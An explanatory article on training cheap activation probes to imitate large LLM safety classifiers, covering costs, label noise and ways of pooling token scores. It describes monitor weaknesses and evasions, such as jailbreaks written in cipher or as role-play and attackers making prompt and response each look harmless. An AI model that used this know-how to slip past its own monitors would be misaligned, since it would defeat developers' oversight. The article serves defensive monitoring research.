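# Distilling expensive language-model safety classifiers into cheap activation probes

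## Why train a small probe to imitate a large safety classifier?

A safety classifier is a program that screens conversations between people and an AI system for content the system's developer forbids, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon. The most accurate classifiers are large language models, and running a second language model over every conversation is expensive. An activation probe is a far smaller classifier, often a single weighted sum, that uses numbers the AI system's own model has already computed. A developer can train a probe to reproduce the large classifier's judgements, a procedure called distillation. In January 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both published accounts of probes built for their own products.

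### What the large classifier does

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer what it would normally refuse, for instance by writing the request in cipher or framing it as role-play. A safety classifier is a separate check. It takes the user's prompt, the model's response, or both together (an exchange) and returns a verdict or score, which the developer's software can use to stop the response.

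The quickest way to get a large safety classifier is to prompt a general-purpose model. The developer writes instructions that describe the forbidden content, adds the conversation, and asks the model for a verdict. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used this method to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They sent a fixed prompt and the user's text to a Gemini model and parsed its answer into a yes or a no. They also tried eight other prompts and saw no significant improvement.

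The alternative is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on labelled examples until it specialises in this one job. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the Anthropic paper that much of this field builds on, started with a "constitution", a plain-English list of what is and isn't allowed. For example, it allowed explaining high-school chemistry but not helping someone purify restricted chemicals. A language model generated harmful and harmless examples to fit the list, and the researchers created more by translating them, paraphrasing them and inserting them into known jailbreaks. They then fine-tuned two classifiers on these examples, one for prompts and one for responses. The guarded system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts that used techniques held out of training, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers.

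### Activations, probes and thresholds

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. Each of the model's layers then updates every token's vector using the vectors of the tokens before it, so the word "mix" ends up with different numbers in a cake recipe and in a question about explosives. These intermediate vectors are called the model's activations. The model has to compute them to produce its next token, but people don't normally examine them.

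A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. Kramár and colleagues trace the linear version to a 2016 paper by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio. It multiplies each number in the activation vector $x$ by a learned weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant $b$:

$$z = w \cdot x + b, \qquad p = \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts the raw score $z$, called the logit, into a probability between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 gives 50%, a logit of 2 gives about 88%, and a logit of −2 gives about 12%. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ so that these probabilities match the labels on a set of examples as closely as possible. The monitored model is the model that talks to the user and whose activations go into the probe. Its weights do not change during training.

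The classifier outputs a probability, so the developer has to pick a threshold above which the system acts. Lowering the threshold reduces the false negative rate (the share of harmful cases that the classifier misses) but raises the false positive rate (the share of harmless cases that it flags). Because nearly all traffic is harmless, even a small false positive rate produces many wrong flags. With a million harmless exchanges a day, a rate of 0.1% means a thousand wrong flags daily. Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds by minimising a weighted error in which a false positive on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack.

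Sharma and colleagues built an early Anthropic prototype to withstand attacks, and it did so through an estimated 3,000 hours or more of a public bug bounty. But it also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a usable product. The later version, with a broader list of permitted content and recalibrated thresholds, raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points.

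### Distillation

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They credit Rich Caruana and his collaborators with showing earlier that a small model could learn what a large group of models had learned. Training can use enormous amounts of computation because it happens once, but a deployed model has to answer huge numbers of users quickly and with little computation. This is also why people train probes today. Hinton and his colleagues therefore trained a cumbersome model first (the teacher), then trained a small one (the student) on the teacher's outputs.

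This worked better than ordinary training because it used soft labels, which are the teacher's full set of probabilities, instead of hard labels, which give only the correct answer. Soft labels also contain information about the wrong answers. For example, a picture of a BMW has a tiny chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than its chance of being mistaken for a carrot. To make such small probabilities affect training, Hinton and his co-authors flattened the distribution by dividing the teacher's logits by a constant, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities.

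"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" tested distillation on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller network trained the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large network's soft labels (its probabilities for each digit) at a temperature of 20, it made 74. In another experiment, every 3 was removed from the smaller network's training examples, so it could learn what a 3 looks like only from the large network's probabilities on other digits. After its bias for that digit was adjusted, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.

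The technique has since become routine. Google used it to train all of its Gemma 3 language models, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025).

Distilling a safety classifier into a probe differs from Hinton's setup in two ways. First, the verdict has only two classes, harmful and harmless, so a soft label is a single number, the teacher's confidence. The second and larger difference is the student's input. Hinton's small network received the same raw images as its teacher and had to learn which features to extract. A probe receives the activations of a large language model that has already processed the text. Because of that processing, a student as simple as a weighted sum might be able to imitate a large teacher, whereas a weighted sum over the raw words would have very little useful information.

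### The cost of a second model

The two improved classifiers built by Sharma and colleagues added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they guarded. Both were versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model. The researchers based the estimate on the price of input and output tokens in a random sample of real Claude.ai queries. They also tested prompted versions of Sonnet as classifiers, which cost more and stopped fewer jailbreaks.

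A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that this overhead and the extra refusals had made the system harder to deploy. They first replaced the two classifiers with a single one that judges the response in the context of the prompt, because attackers had learned to make the prompt and response each look harmless on their own. The new classifier was harder to fool but cost about 50% more to run than the pair it replaced. Kramár and colleagues point out that monitoring every interaction with a model as capable as the one being monitored could double the cost of the service.

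Using a smaller classifier would save money but weaken protection against jailbreaks. When Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five different sizes on the same data, robustness to jailbreaks rose consistently with size.

A probe needs far less computation than a separate classifier. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues illustrate this with Google's open models, presumably because Claude's dimensions are secret. Their example is a probe that uses the activations from every layer of Gemma 3 27B, a model with 27 billion parameters (learned weights). For each token, the probe performs one multiplication and one addition per activation, which is $2Ld$ operations for $L$ layers and vectors of width $d$. With their values of $L = 46$ and $d = 4096$, that is about 377,000 operations. A separate classifier has to run the token through its entire network, which takes about two operations per parameter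 by a standard approximation. For a small classifier of 4 billion parameters, such as Gemma 3 4B, that is about 8 billion operations per token, some 21,000 times as many as the probe.

The dimensions in this illustration are wrong. Ji (2025), in *Gemma explained*, a post on Google's developer blog, prints the architecture of Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers and a width of 5,376. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), a study of how much computation language models can do without writing anything down, lists the same two numbers. (A 4,096 does appear in Google's printout, as the width of an intermediate step inside each layer, which might be where the figure came from.) The correction makes the probe nearly twice as expensive:

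| | As published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 46 | 62 |
| Width of each activation vector | 4,096 | 5,376 |
| Probe, operations per token | 376,832 | 666,624 |
| 4-billion-parameter classifier, operations per token | about 8 billion | about 8 billion |
| Ratio | about 21,000 | about 12,000 |

The figure of 8 billion operations is also an overestimate. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* lists 3,209 million parameters for the 4B model outside its embedding table, which turns tokens into their first vectors. Counting only those parameters lowers the classifier's total to about 6.4 billion operations and the ratio to about 9,600. The probe still needs far less computation. Gemma 3 27B itself uses roughly 54 billion operations per token. The small classifier adds about 15% to that, even at 8 billion operations, and the probe adds about a thousandth of one percent. Kramár and colleagues,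 comparing different probes with Gemini classifiers, also report a cost advantage of more than 10,000 times.

These figures are counts of arithmetic operations, which are only part of an operator's actual bill. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues assumed an overhead of 0.1% for a probe, compared with roughly 25% for a Haiku filter on Sonnet. They call the 0.1% illustrative because the real number depends on confidential details of the model.

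The probe needs little extra compute only because it reuses activations that the monitored model already computes to answer the user. If a developer had to run Gemma 3 27B solely to obtain activations for a probe, that would take nearly seven times as much compute as running the 4-billion-parameter classifier, and the case for using the probe would no longer hold.

### What the probe gives up

A prompted classifier can reason in writing before it gives a verdict. If a user asks for three harmless-looking chemicals, it can first work out what they make together. Each token it writes feeds back into the model, so writing more allows more sequential computation. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* counts the operations that have to happen one after another. By its count, a single pass through Gemma 3 27B at full context length involves at most 11,662 sequential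 steps, and writing lets a model exceed that limit. By the same counting rules, the weighted sum of an all-layer probe adds about 20 steps. If the monitored model hasn't already worked out what the chemicals make while writing its reply, the probe has almost no capacity to do so afterwards.

The probe's disadvantage is subtler relative to a fine-tuned classifier. Like probes, those classifiers generally give a score without written reasoning, and the response classifier of Sharma and colleagues even ends in a linear function of its final activations, as a linear probe does. But the fine-tuned classifier's whole network is trained to judge whether text is harmful, while the probe uses activations from a network trained to do something else.

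A probe also can't take instructions. When the rules change, the operator of a prompted classifier edits the prompt, and the new rules apply from the next conversation. A probe's policy is stored only in its weights, so changing the rules requires new labels and new training. Fine-tuned classifiers have the same weakness, though Sharma and colleagues reduced it by generating their training data from the written constitution. They note that data made this way can also train linear probes.

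A reviewer can ask a prompted classifier why it flagged a conversation, though its reasons may not be reliable, whereas a probe gives only a number. Looking at the activations directly doesn't help much, because training never pushes them to resemble human language. Large language models also handle unfamiliar kinds of input better than probes do, which Kramár and colleagues attribute to the models' generality.

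How much these losses matter depends on how the developer uses the probe. If the probe replaces the teacher and classifies exchanges alone, the whole system has every weakness described above. In a cascade, the probe scores every exchange, and those scores determine when the system calls the teacher. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested probes in both roles. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues chose a cascade for the system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5.

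## Where do the probe's training labels come from, and what does it learn from them?

A developer trains a probe the same way whether it will work alone or in front of the teacher, and the labels largely decide what it detects. In distillation the teacher supplies those labels, and the work has five steps:

1. The developer gathers exchanges, either from real users or from a language model instructed to write them.
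2. The teacher scores each exchange.
3. The developer stores the score as a hard label (harmful or harmless) or a soft label (a probability).
4. The monitored model processes the same text, and the developer's software copies out its activations.
5. An optimiser adjusts the probe's weights until its output for each exchange is as close as possible to the stored label.

The teacher reads each training exchange only once, and afterwards the developer can train any number of probes on the stored labels.

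Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, followed these steps with public data. They took 1,000 prompts from each of two collections, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat, and had six open models write completions. Llama-Guard-3-8B, an open safety classifier from Meta, then labelled each prompt and completion as safe or unsafe. The label covers the whole exchange while activations exist for every token, so the researchers averaged the activations over the completion. They trained linear probes on 600 of the 1,000 exchanges and kept the rest for validation and testing. On BeaverTails, the probe gave a random unsafe exchange a higher score than a random safe one 96.5% of the time. On Toxic-chat the figure was 88.6%. (This measure is called AUROC; guessing gives 50%.)

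Saving the activations is hard because there are so many of them. A model with the dimensions of Gemma 3 27B produces about 333,000 numbers per token across all its layers. At two bytes each, an exchange of 1,000 tokens takes up about 670 megabytes, and 70,000 such exchanges would fill 47 terabytes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that moving saved activations in and out of storage took far longer than recomputing them, so they ran the monitored model inside the training loop and trained several probes at once on the fresh activations. Kramár and colleagues, who used one layer and trained mostly on short prompts, found it easier to load the activations once and make 1,000 passes over the full set.

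### Soft labels and hard labels

The usual measure of the distance between the probe's probability $p$ and the label $q$ is the cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,q \ln p \;-\; (1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

With a hard label, $q$ is 0 or 1 and one of the two terms disappears. With a soft label both terms remain, and the loss is smallest when $p = q$. Training acts on $p$ through the logit $z$, so it needs the slope of the loss with respect to $z$:

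$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial p} = \frac{p-q}{p(1-p)}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dz} = p(1-p), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z} = p - q$$

The slope, or gradient, is the probe's score minus the teacher's. If the teacher gives an exchange 0.8 and the probe gives it 0.6, the gradient is −0.2. Training then raises the probe's logit, and on this example it would stop once the probe's score also reached 0.8.

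Now suppose the developer discards the 0.8 and draws a hard label at random, with an 80% chance of "harmful". The gradient is $p - 1$ with probability $q$ and $p$ with probability $1 - q$, so its average is

$$q(p-1) + (1-q)p = p - q$$

The average gradient is still −0.2, but any single draw gives either −0.4 or +0.6. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, which is 0.4 here, twice the size of the average gradient. The noise cancels over many examples, so a probe trained on hard labels can end up with the same weights, but it needs more data. When the teacher gives 0.99, the standard deviation is only about 0.1. Soft labels therefore save the most data where the teacher is unsure.

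In practice developers make hard labels by rounding the teacher's scores rather than by sampling at random, so 0.51 and 0.99 both become 1. More data doesn't fix this, because every copy of an exchange that the teacher scored at 0.51 gets the label 1 and pushes the probe's score towards 1.

Soft labels require a teacher that produces probabilities. A fine-tuned classifier does this, but a prompted model usually writes its verdict in words. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, got probabilities from prompted models by giving each one two prewritten continuations, one for each verdict. They measured the likelihood the model assigned to each continuation and converted the two likelihoods into one probability. This also avoided the problem of models refusing to discuss the text. They used these models only for comparison with their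 probes, but a developer could get soft labels the same way.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared hard and soft labels. A language model wrote their training exchanges to order, so each exchange already had a hard label. They replaced these with soft labels, which were probabilities from a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, and trained a probe on Sonnet 4's activations. They report in a footnote, without giving figures, that the two kinds of label led to similar performance.

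That is less surprising given that Anthropic trains this type of classifier on the same kind of synthetic text, so its probabilities are probably close to the pipeline's own labels. The pipeline's hard labels come from what the writing model was instructed to produce, not from rounding the teacher's scores, so they provide independent information, and they are probably correct most of the time.

The comparison therefore doesn't test the harder case of real traffic. Synthetic prompts are written to be harmful or harmless, so they come with labels the developer can still use if the teacher classifies them badly. Real users' prompts have no such labels, and the teacher's classifications may be the only ones available, in which case the probe learns the teacher's errors too.

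### Label sources in the published projects

Researchers often describe all of these probes as cheap substitutes for large classifiers, but only some of them are products of distillation.

| Study | Training text | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham, Peng and colleagues | About 70,000 synthetic prompts, half harmful | The instructions for writing each prompt |
| Cunningham, Wei and colleagues | Synthetic exchanges | Probabilities from a fine-tuned classifier |
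| McKenzie and colleagues | Synthetic messages | GPT-4o, which also wrote the text |
| Kramár and colleagues | Attack prompts, harmless security questions, user traffic, synthetic conversations | Cybersecurity experts for the short attacks and security questions |
| Bakker and Louizos | Public prompts with fresh completions | Verdicts from Llama-Guard-3-8B |

Anthropic's 2026 probe and the Qualcomm probes of Bakker and Louizos are distilled in the strict sense, because each learned to reproduce the output of a separate safety classifier that read finished text. Anthropic's 2025 study used no teacher classifier to label its training set. Claude 3.5 models wrote prompts under a constitution, and a prompt written as an attempt to get bioweapons information was labeled harmful from the start. These labels need no separate classification step, but they are correct only if the model followed its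 instructions. If it wrote a harmless prompt when asked for a dangerous one, the label is wrong.

McKenzie and colleagues fall somewhere in between. Their probes detect high-stakes interactions, meaning conversations that could lead to serious real-world harm, a broader category than forbidden requests. GPT-4o generated situations with high or low stakes and wrote user messages to fit them. It then rated each message's stakes, and its confidence in that rating, from 1 to 10. The researchers threw out every message with a stakes score between 4 and 7 or a confidence below 8. They labelled their test sets, which are mostly real text, with the same ratings and filters, and found high agreement when they annotated a portion by hand.

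The filter makes the labels more reliable, but it removes borderline cases from both training and testing. Those cases are the hardest for a deployed probe, and scores on the filtered test sets are weak evidence of how well it would handle them.

Kramár and colleagues had cybersecurity experts select and label short attack prompts, along with harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. They also used ordinary coding and chat traffic, stripped of personal information, as harmless examples. They suspect that labelling errors account for some of the poor scores.

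Labels also matter in testing, because scores on a test set labelled by the teacher measure agreement with the teacher rather than with the truth. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026), which describes training small safety classifiers from a larger one, uses no teacher labels in its test set. The figures of 96.5% and 88.6% from Bakker and Louizos, by contrast, measure how well a probe predicts Llama Guard's verdict, not whether that verdict is right. In the *Recipe*'s tests, the same guard was the best candidate, yet it wrongly flagged 6.8% of harmless examples and reached a macro-F1 of 0.517. (Macro-F1 combines missed cases and wrong flags, averaged over categories; a perfect classifier gets 1.) Part of the low score may come from translating the guard's categories into a different set of seven.

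Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had a milder form of the problem. About 2,500 of their harmful test prompts came from people attacking an earlier system, and a prompt qualified only if an output classifier had judged the response harmful, which excluded attacks that fooled that classifier.

### What a label leaves open

A label records whether an exchange is harmful but not why. If all the harmful examples in the training set are long and all the harmless ones are short, a probe can fit the labels perfectly by measuring length.

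McKenzie and colleagues had this problem when they first asked GPT-4o for examples directly, because the messages relied on a few telltale words. To fix this, they generated situations first and messages second, then trained a crude classifier that uses only which words occur, not their order. They dropped messages whose labels were obvious from words such as "minor" or "trivial".

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, measured this problem in probes that look for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page or file to hijack an AI system that reads it. In the standard test for such probes, text length and position in the conversation alone gave an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.98, without using a model. When Kale and Vishwanath removed the injection from a conversation and left the rest unchanged, standard probes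 still raised an alarm in 41–80% of cases. Adding such matched harmless cases to the training set cut the false-alarm rate on them to 4–27% in applications that the probes had seen during training.

The labels in that experiment were correct throughout, but the change to the training set altered which wrong rules fit them. A developer who distils a teacher has to consider which wrong rules the chosen text will rule out, because even with a perfect teacher, the probe can learn a shortcut that matches every label.

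### How much data a probe needs

A probe needs little training data by the standards of language models. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues used about 25% of the exchanges available to them and found that using more did not help. Bakker and Louizos used 600. Such small training sets are probably enough because the monitored model's activations already contain most of the information the probe needs.

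The kind of training text matters more than the amount. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on synthetic messages, then continued training on a few examples from the setting where the probe would be used, such as medical dialogues. As few as 32 of these examples clearly improved the probes. Mean AUROC rose from 0.91 to 0.94, according to a LessWrong post about the study, also called *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. With 256 examples it exceeded 0.97, better than a prompted Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Even then, probes trained on both kinds of data did better than probes trained on the new examples alone.

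However, half of those 32 examples were high-stakes. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, a developer has to search about 160,000 exchanges of live traffic to find 16 positives.

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied what to do when positives are this scarce, using probes that detect spam and dishonest answers. With between 1 and 10 positive examples, training on all the available negatives (1,750 for spam) instead of equal numbers of positives and negatives raised the AUROC of their five best probes by about 0.05 on average. With 50 or more positives, the advantage almost vanished. They also had a language model write additional spam from the real examples. Doubling the positives this way helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but multiplying them by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, apparently because the probes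 began to fit the language model's style. Spam is an easy concept for a modern model, so a subtle category of harm could well require more positive examples.

### When almost every positive label is wrong

All of the positives in that study were correct. When a teacher labels raw traffic, most of them may not be.

Suppose a million exchanges include 100 harmful ones, and the teacher catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. That false positive rate is realistic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

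| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Share of these labels that are wrong | about 92% | about 0.001% | about 0.1% |

The teacher labels 99.9% of examples correctly, but 92% of its positive labels are wrong. With the 6.8% false positive rate from the *Recipe*, it would wrongly flag 68,000 of every million harmless examples, and 99.9% of its positive labels would be wrong.

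The negative labels, by contrast, are nearly perfect, and they would be even without a teacher. A developer who labeled the whole million "harmless" without reading any of it would make only 100 mistakes. This is a good argument for the mix that Kramár and colleagues chose, which takes harmless examples from traffic and attacks from people.

A developer who also wants positives from traffic can clean up the flags in several ways. The easiest is to use a stricter threshold. Suppose this cuts the false positive rate to 0.01% and recall to 70%. That leaves 70 correct flags and 100 wrong ones, so 59% of the flags are wrong. But 30 harmful exchanges are now labeled "harmless", up from 10, and they are probably the subtle ones most needed to train the probe.

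A second judge can re-read only the 1,090 flagged exchanges, which costs almost nothing compared with the first million calls. If it keeps 90% of the correct flags and rejects 95% of the wrong ones, 81 correct and 50 wrong flags remain, so 38% of the remaining flags are wrong. This only works if the two judges make different mistakes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that two classifiers they had fine-tuned on the same data ranked jailbreak attempts more similarly than a classifier and a probe did, so a second judge from the same family may repeat many of the first judge's errors.

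People can also review the flags and correct the wrong ones. At two minutes each, 1,090 flags would take about 36 hours, which is feasible. Searching the rest for the 10 missed cases isn't realistic, because it would take more than 33,000 hours.

Resampling, which changes the ratio of positives to negatives in the training set, is the weakest remedy here. If a developer repeats every flagged exchange 100 times, 92% of the positives are still wrong. Keeping only 1% of the negatives reduces the compute needed for training but leaves the same share of positives wrong. It also shifts every logit up by about $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$, so the developer has to subtract that amount or choose a new threshold.

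Adding positives from other sources reduces the share that are wrong. With 10,000 synthetic or expert-written attacks in the set, the 1,000 wrong flags make up only 9% of the positives. But the shortcut problem can recur. If most harmful examples are synthetic and all harmless ones come from users, the probe can do well by recognising synthetic text, so the developer needs harmless synthetic examples too.

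### Can the probe be better than its teacher?

It can, if the teacher's mistakes are random. Let $\eta$ be the true probability that an exchange with given activations is harmful. Let the teacher flag harmful exchanges at a rate $r$ and harmless ones at a rate $f$, whatever else they contain. The probability of a positive label is then

$$r\eta + f(1-\eta) = f + (r - f)\,\eta$$

With enough data, a sufficiently flexible probe would learn this value. Because $r$ is larger than $f$, the value increases with $\eta$, so the probe ranks exchanges correctly even though its labels are noisy. In the example, the probe would give clearly harmful exchanges 0.9 and clearly harmless ones 0.001. Any threshold between these values would separate the two groups perfectly, which the teacher failed to do.

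A probe on all layers of a large model has hundreds of thousands of weights, far more than 1,090 positives, so with a finite training set it could partly memorise the wrong flags instead of averaging them out. Kramár and colleagues saw little or no overfitting after 1,000 passes over their data, though people had labelled many of their examples. In *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, trained probes to detect personal information in messages to a Japanese company's AI agents. In one experiment, it randomly mislabelled between 1% and 50% of the training data. Probes on raw activations did worse than probes on features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into more interpretable parts.

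The formula above no longer applies when the teacher's mistakes are systematic. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 wrong flags are farmers' questions about pesticide doses, out of 800 such questions in the traffic. The flag rate $f$ is now 75% for pesticide questions and close to zero for everything else. A well-trained probe gives pesticide questions a score near 0.75, because 75% of them are labelled harmful. They also outnumber real harmful exchanges among the positives by more than six to one, so learning to recognise pesticides is one of the quickest ways to reduce the loss. Training on more traffic labelled by the same teacher only reinforces the mistake. The probe also learns the teacher's systematic misses. If the teacher never recognises a harmful request disguised as a riddle, every such riddle is labelled harmless in the training data.

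A limited probe may happen not to copy a teacher's systematic mistake, but correcting one deliberately requires information from outside the teacher. Brown and Russell (2026) give an example in *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*. A language model answered 45% of a set of algebra questions correctly, while a probe on the same model's activations, trained on the correct answers, reached 52%. The activations contained information that the model did not use in its answers, but the probe needed true labels to find it.

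The other option is to correct the teacher before distilling it, so that the student doesn't learn those mistakes. *SAGE* (Le, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn does this for search results, a task that doesn't involve probes or safety verdicts. Experts label a few hundred examples, and a language model judges the same ones under a written policy. Where they disagree, staff work out whether the judge, the expert or the policy is wrong and correct it. In one round, the mistakes were the experts'. Over four rounds, agreement between the judge and the experts rose from 0.67 to 0.77 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. LinkedIn then distilled the judge into a student that costs 92 times less to run.

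### Labels from live traffic

Little has been published on probes trained on a judge's verdicts about production traffic. Bakker and Louizos probably come closest. They used prompts from Toxic-chat, which people had typed into a public chatbot, but they used only 1,000 of them, and other models wrote new completions. Kramár and colleagues used real traffic only as harmless training examples. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues suggest training data that better represents production traffic as future work.

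Privacy is one obstacle to training probes on real traffic. Goodfire trained its probes entirely on synthetic messages because the real ones contained users' personal data, and it had no access to Rakuten's traffic during development. Other developers may well train on real traffic, particularly when they retrain probes after launch, but commercial secrecy may keep them from saying so. For now, the public evidence that distillation works comes from text with a far higher share of harmful examples than ordinary use, where errors in the teacher's labels would have done much less damage.

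## How does one verdict on a whole conversation train a score for each token?

The teacher labels a finished exchange once, but the probe scores every token, because each token has its own activations. To stop a dangerous response before the user has all of it, a developer must act on those scores while the model is still writing. But the training data doesn't show which tokens made an exchange harmful. For example, a 1,000-token answer labelled "harmful" may open with 300 tokens of ordinary chemistry.

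The simplest solution is to copy the verdict to every token, and some researchers still do. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) fits its harmfulness and dishonesty probes this way. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues point out that this method fails when harmful and harmless exchanges share an opening. Suppose 100 training exchanges start with the same harmless text, and 50 of them go on to give dangerous instructions. The activations over the shared text are identical in all 100, so the probe must give each shared token the same score in every exchange. Because half the exchanges are labeled harmful, the cross-entropy loss is smallest when that score is 0.5, even though the shared text is harmless.

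Labelling each token would avoid this, but nobody has a reliable way to do it automatically. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025), a study of stopping harmful responses early, tried several methods. One marked a token as harmful if a safety-trained model and an uncensored model disagreed strongly about how likely it was. Another had GPT-4o-mini delete words until the response became harmless, then marked the deleted words. The researchers checked the labels by hand, found neither method reliable enough, and used a rule of thumb based on parts of speech instead. A prompted teacher could judge the response so far after each token, but a 1,000-token response would then need 1,000 verdicts.

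Most published probes are therefore still trained on one verdict per conversation. Kramár et al. and Cunningham, Peng et al. screen only prompts, which are complete when the probe sees them, so they can combine the token scores into one number and compare it with the verdict. Cunningham, Wei et al. also monitor responses as the model writes them, so they had to change the training loss.

### Combining token scores into one number

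Let $z_j = w \cdot x_j + b$ be the probe's score at token $j$ in a text of $n$ tokens. The simplest combination is the mean:

$$f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} z_j$$

Because each score is a weighted sum, the average of the scores equals the score of the average activation vector. Training therefore needs only one vector per text. The drawback is that averaging dilutes a few high scores in a long text. If 20 tokens in a 100,000-token text score +5 and the rest score −1, the mean is about −0.999, compared with −1 without those 20 tokens.

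Cunningham, Peng and colleagues kept the mean for training but changed how they used the trained probe. They scored each token, computed an exponential moving average (EMA) from left to right, and took its highest value:

$$E_0 = 0, \qquad E_j = \alpha s_j + (1-\alpha)E_{j-1}, \qquad f_{\text{EMA}} = \max_j E_j$$

With their $\alpha$ of 0.5, the current token gets half the weight, the one before it a quarter, and so on. They used probabilities for $s_j$, while Kramár and colleagues tested the same method with raw scores. Single tokens vary much more than averages over a whole text, so a probe trained on averages can give erratic scores to individual tokens. To counter this, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues penalized large probe weights 100 times as strongly as they did for their single-token probes.

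An attention probe learns which tokens matter. In the version by Kramár and colleagues, a small neural network first turns each activation vector $x_j$ into a shorter vector $y_j$. Each of $H$ "heads" then has a query vector $q_h$, which sets how much weight a token gets, and a value vector $v_h$, which sets the token's score:

$$f_{\text{attn}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{\sum_j e^{q_h \cdot y_j}\,(v_h \cdot y_j)}{\sum_j e^{q_h \cdot y_j}}$$

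This looks expensive to recompute at every new token, but it isn't. For one head, let $A_n$ be the weighted average after $n$ tokens and let $\beta$ be the new token's share of the total weight so far. Then

$$A_{n+1} = A_n + \beta\,(v_h \cdot y_{n+1} - A_n)$$

The software has to remember only the current average and the total weight.

The weights in an attention probe still add up to 1 over the whole text, so a long enough text can dilute them too. For 20 tokens to get half the total weight in a text of 1,000 tokens, their attention scores must be about 3.9 higher than those of the other tokens. In a text of 100,000, the gap has to be 8.5. Training only on short prompts does little to teach a probe such a large gap.

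Kramár and colleagues introduced two alternatives. MultiMax drops the average and takes each head's highest token score:

$$f_{\text{MultiMax}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_j\,(v_h \cdot y_j)$$

The other is the maximum of rolling attention-weighted means. It computes an attention-weighted average inside a short window of $m$ tokens, slides the window along the text, and keeps the highest result. For one head:

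$$\bar v_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-m+1}^{t} e^{q \cdot y_j}\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-m+1}^{t} e^{q \cdot y_j}}, \qquad f_{\text{rolling}} = \max_t \bar v_t$$

They used windows of 10 tokens and 10 heads by default. The weights add up to 1 within each window, so text outside it has no effect on the window's score. The idea builds on a simpler probe by McKenzie and colleagues, who took the maximum of plain rolling means over 40 tokens.

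The following table applies each rule to the same invented scores. Dangerous tokens are adjacent and score +5, and all other tokens score −1. In the rows with attention, each token's score is also its attention score.

| Rule | 20 dangerous tokens in 1,000 | 20 dangerous tokens in 100,000 | One stray +5 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.88 | −0.999 | −1.00 |
| Attention-weighted mean | 4.35 | −0.55 | −0.98 |
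| EMA, then maximum | 5.00 | 5.00 | 2.00 |
| Maximum (MultiMax with one head) | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Maximum of 10-token rolling means | 5.00 | 5.00 | −0.40 |
| The same with attention weights | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.87 |

The attention probe detects the passage in the short text but not in the long one. In Kramár and colleagues' results on long prompts, their attention probe raises no false alarms and misses most attacks, as expected from the arithmetic, although they describe its problem as too many false alarms.

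The last column shows the risk of taking a maximum. If a harmless token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring +5 by accident, a 1,000-token text contains such a token about 1% of the time, and a 100,000-token text does about 63% of the time. A plain rolling mean filters out a lone spike. Attention weights can restore the spike, as in the last row, unless the probe learns a query that differs from its value.

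No rule is best for every task. McKenzie and colleagues got their best results with attention, the plain mean and softmax, which weights each token by its own score. They suggest that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on the whole conversation. Rules based on a maximum came close only on a set of medical texts, possibly because a few specific words are enough to classify those texts. Using only the last token's score did poorly throughout. But Tillman and Mossing (2025) found in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* that the last token worked much better than an average of normalised activations on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

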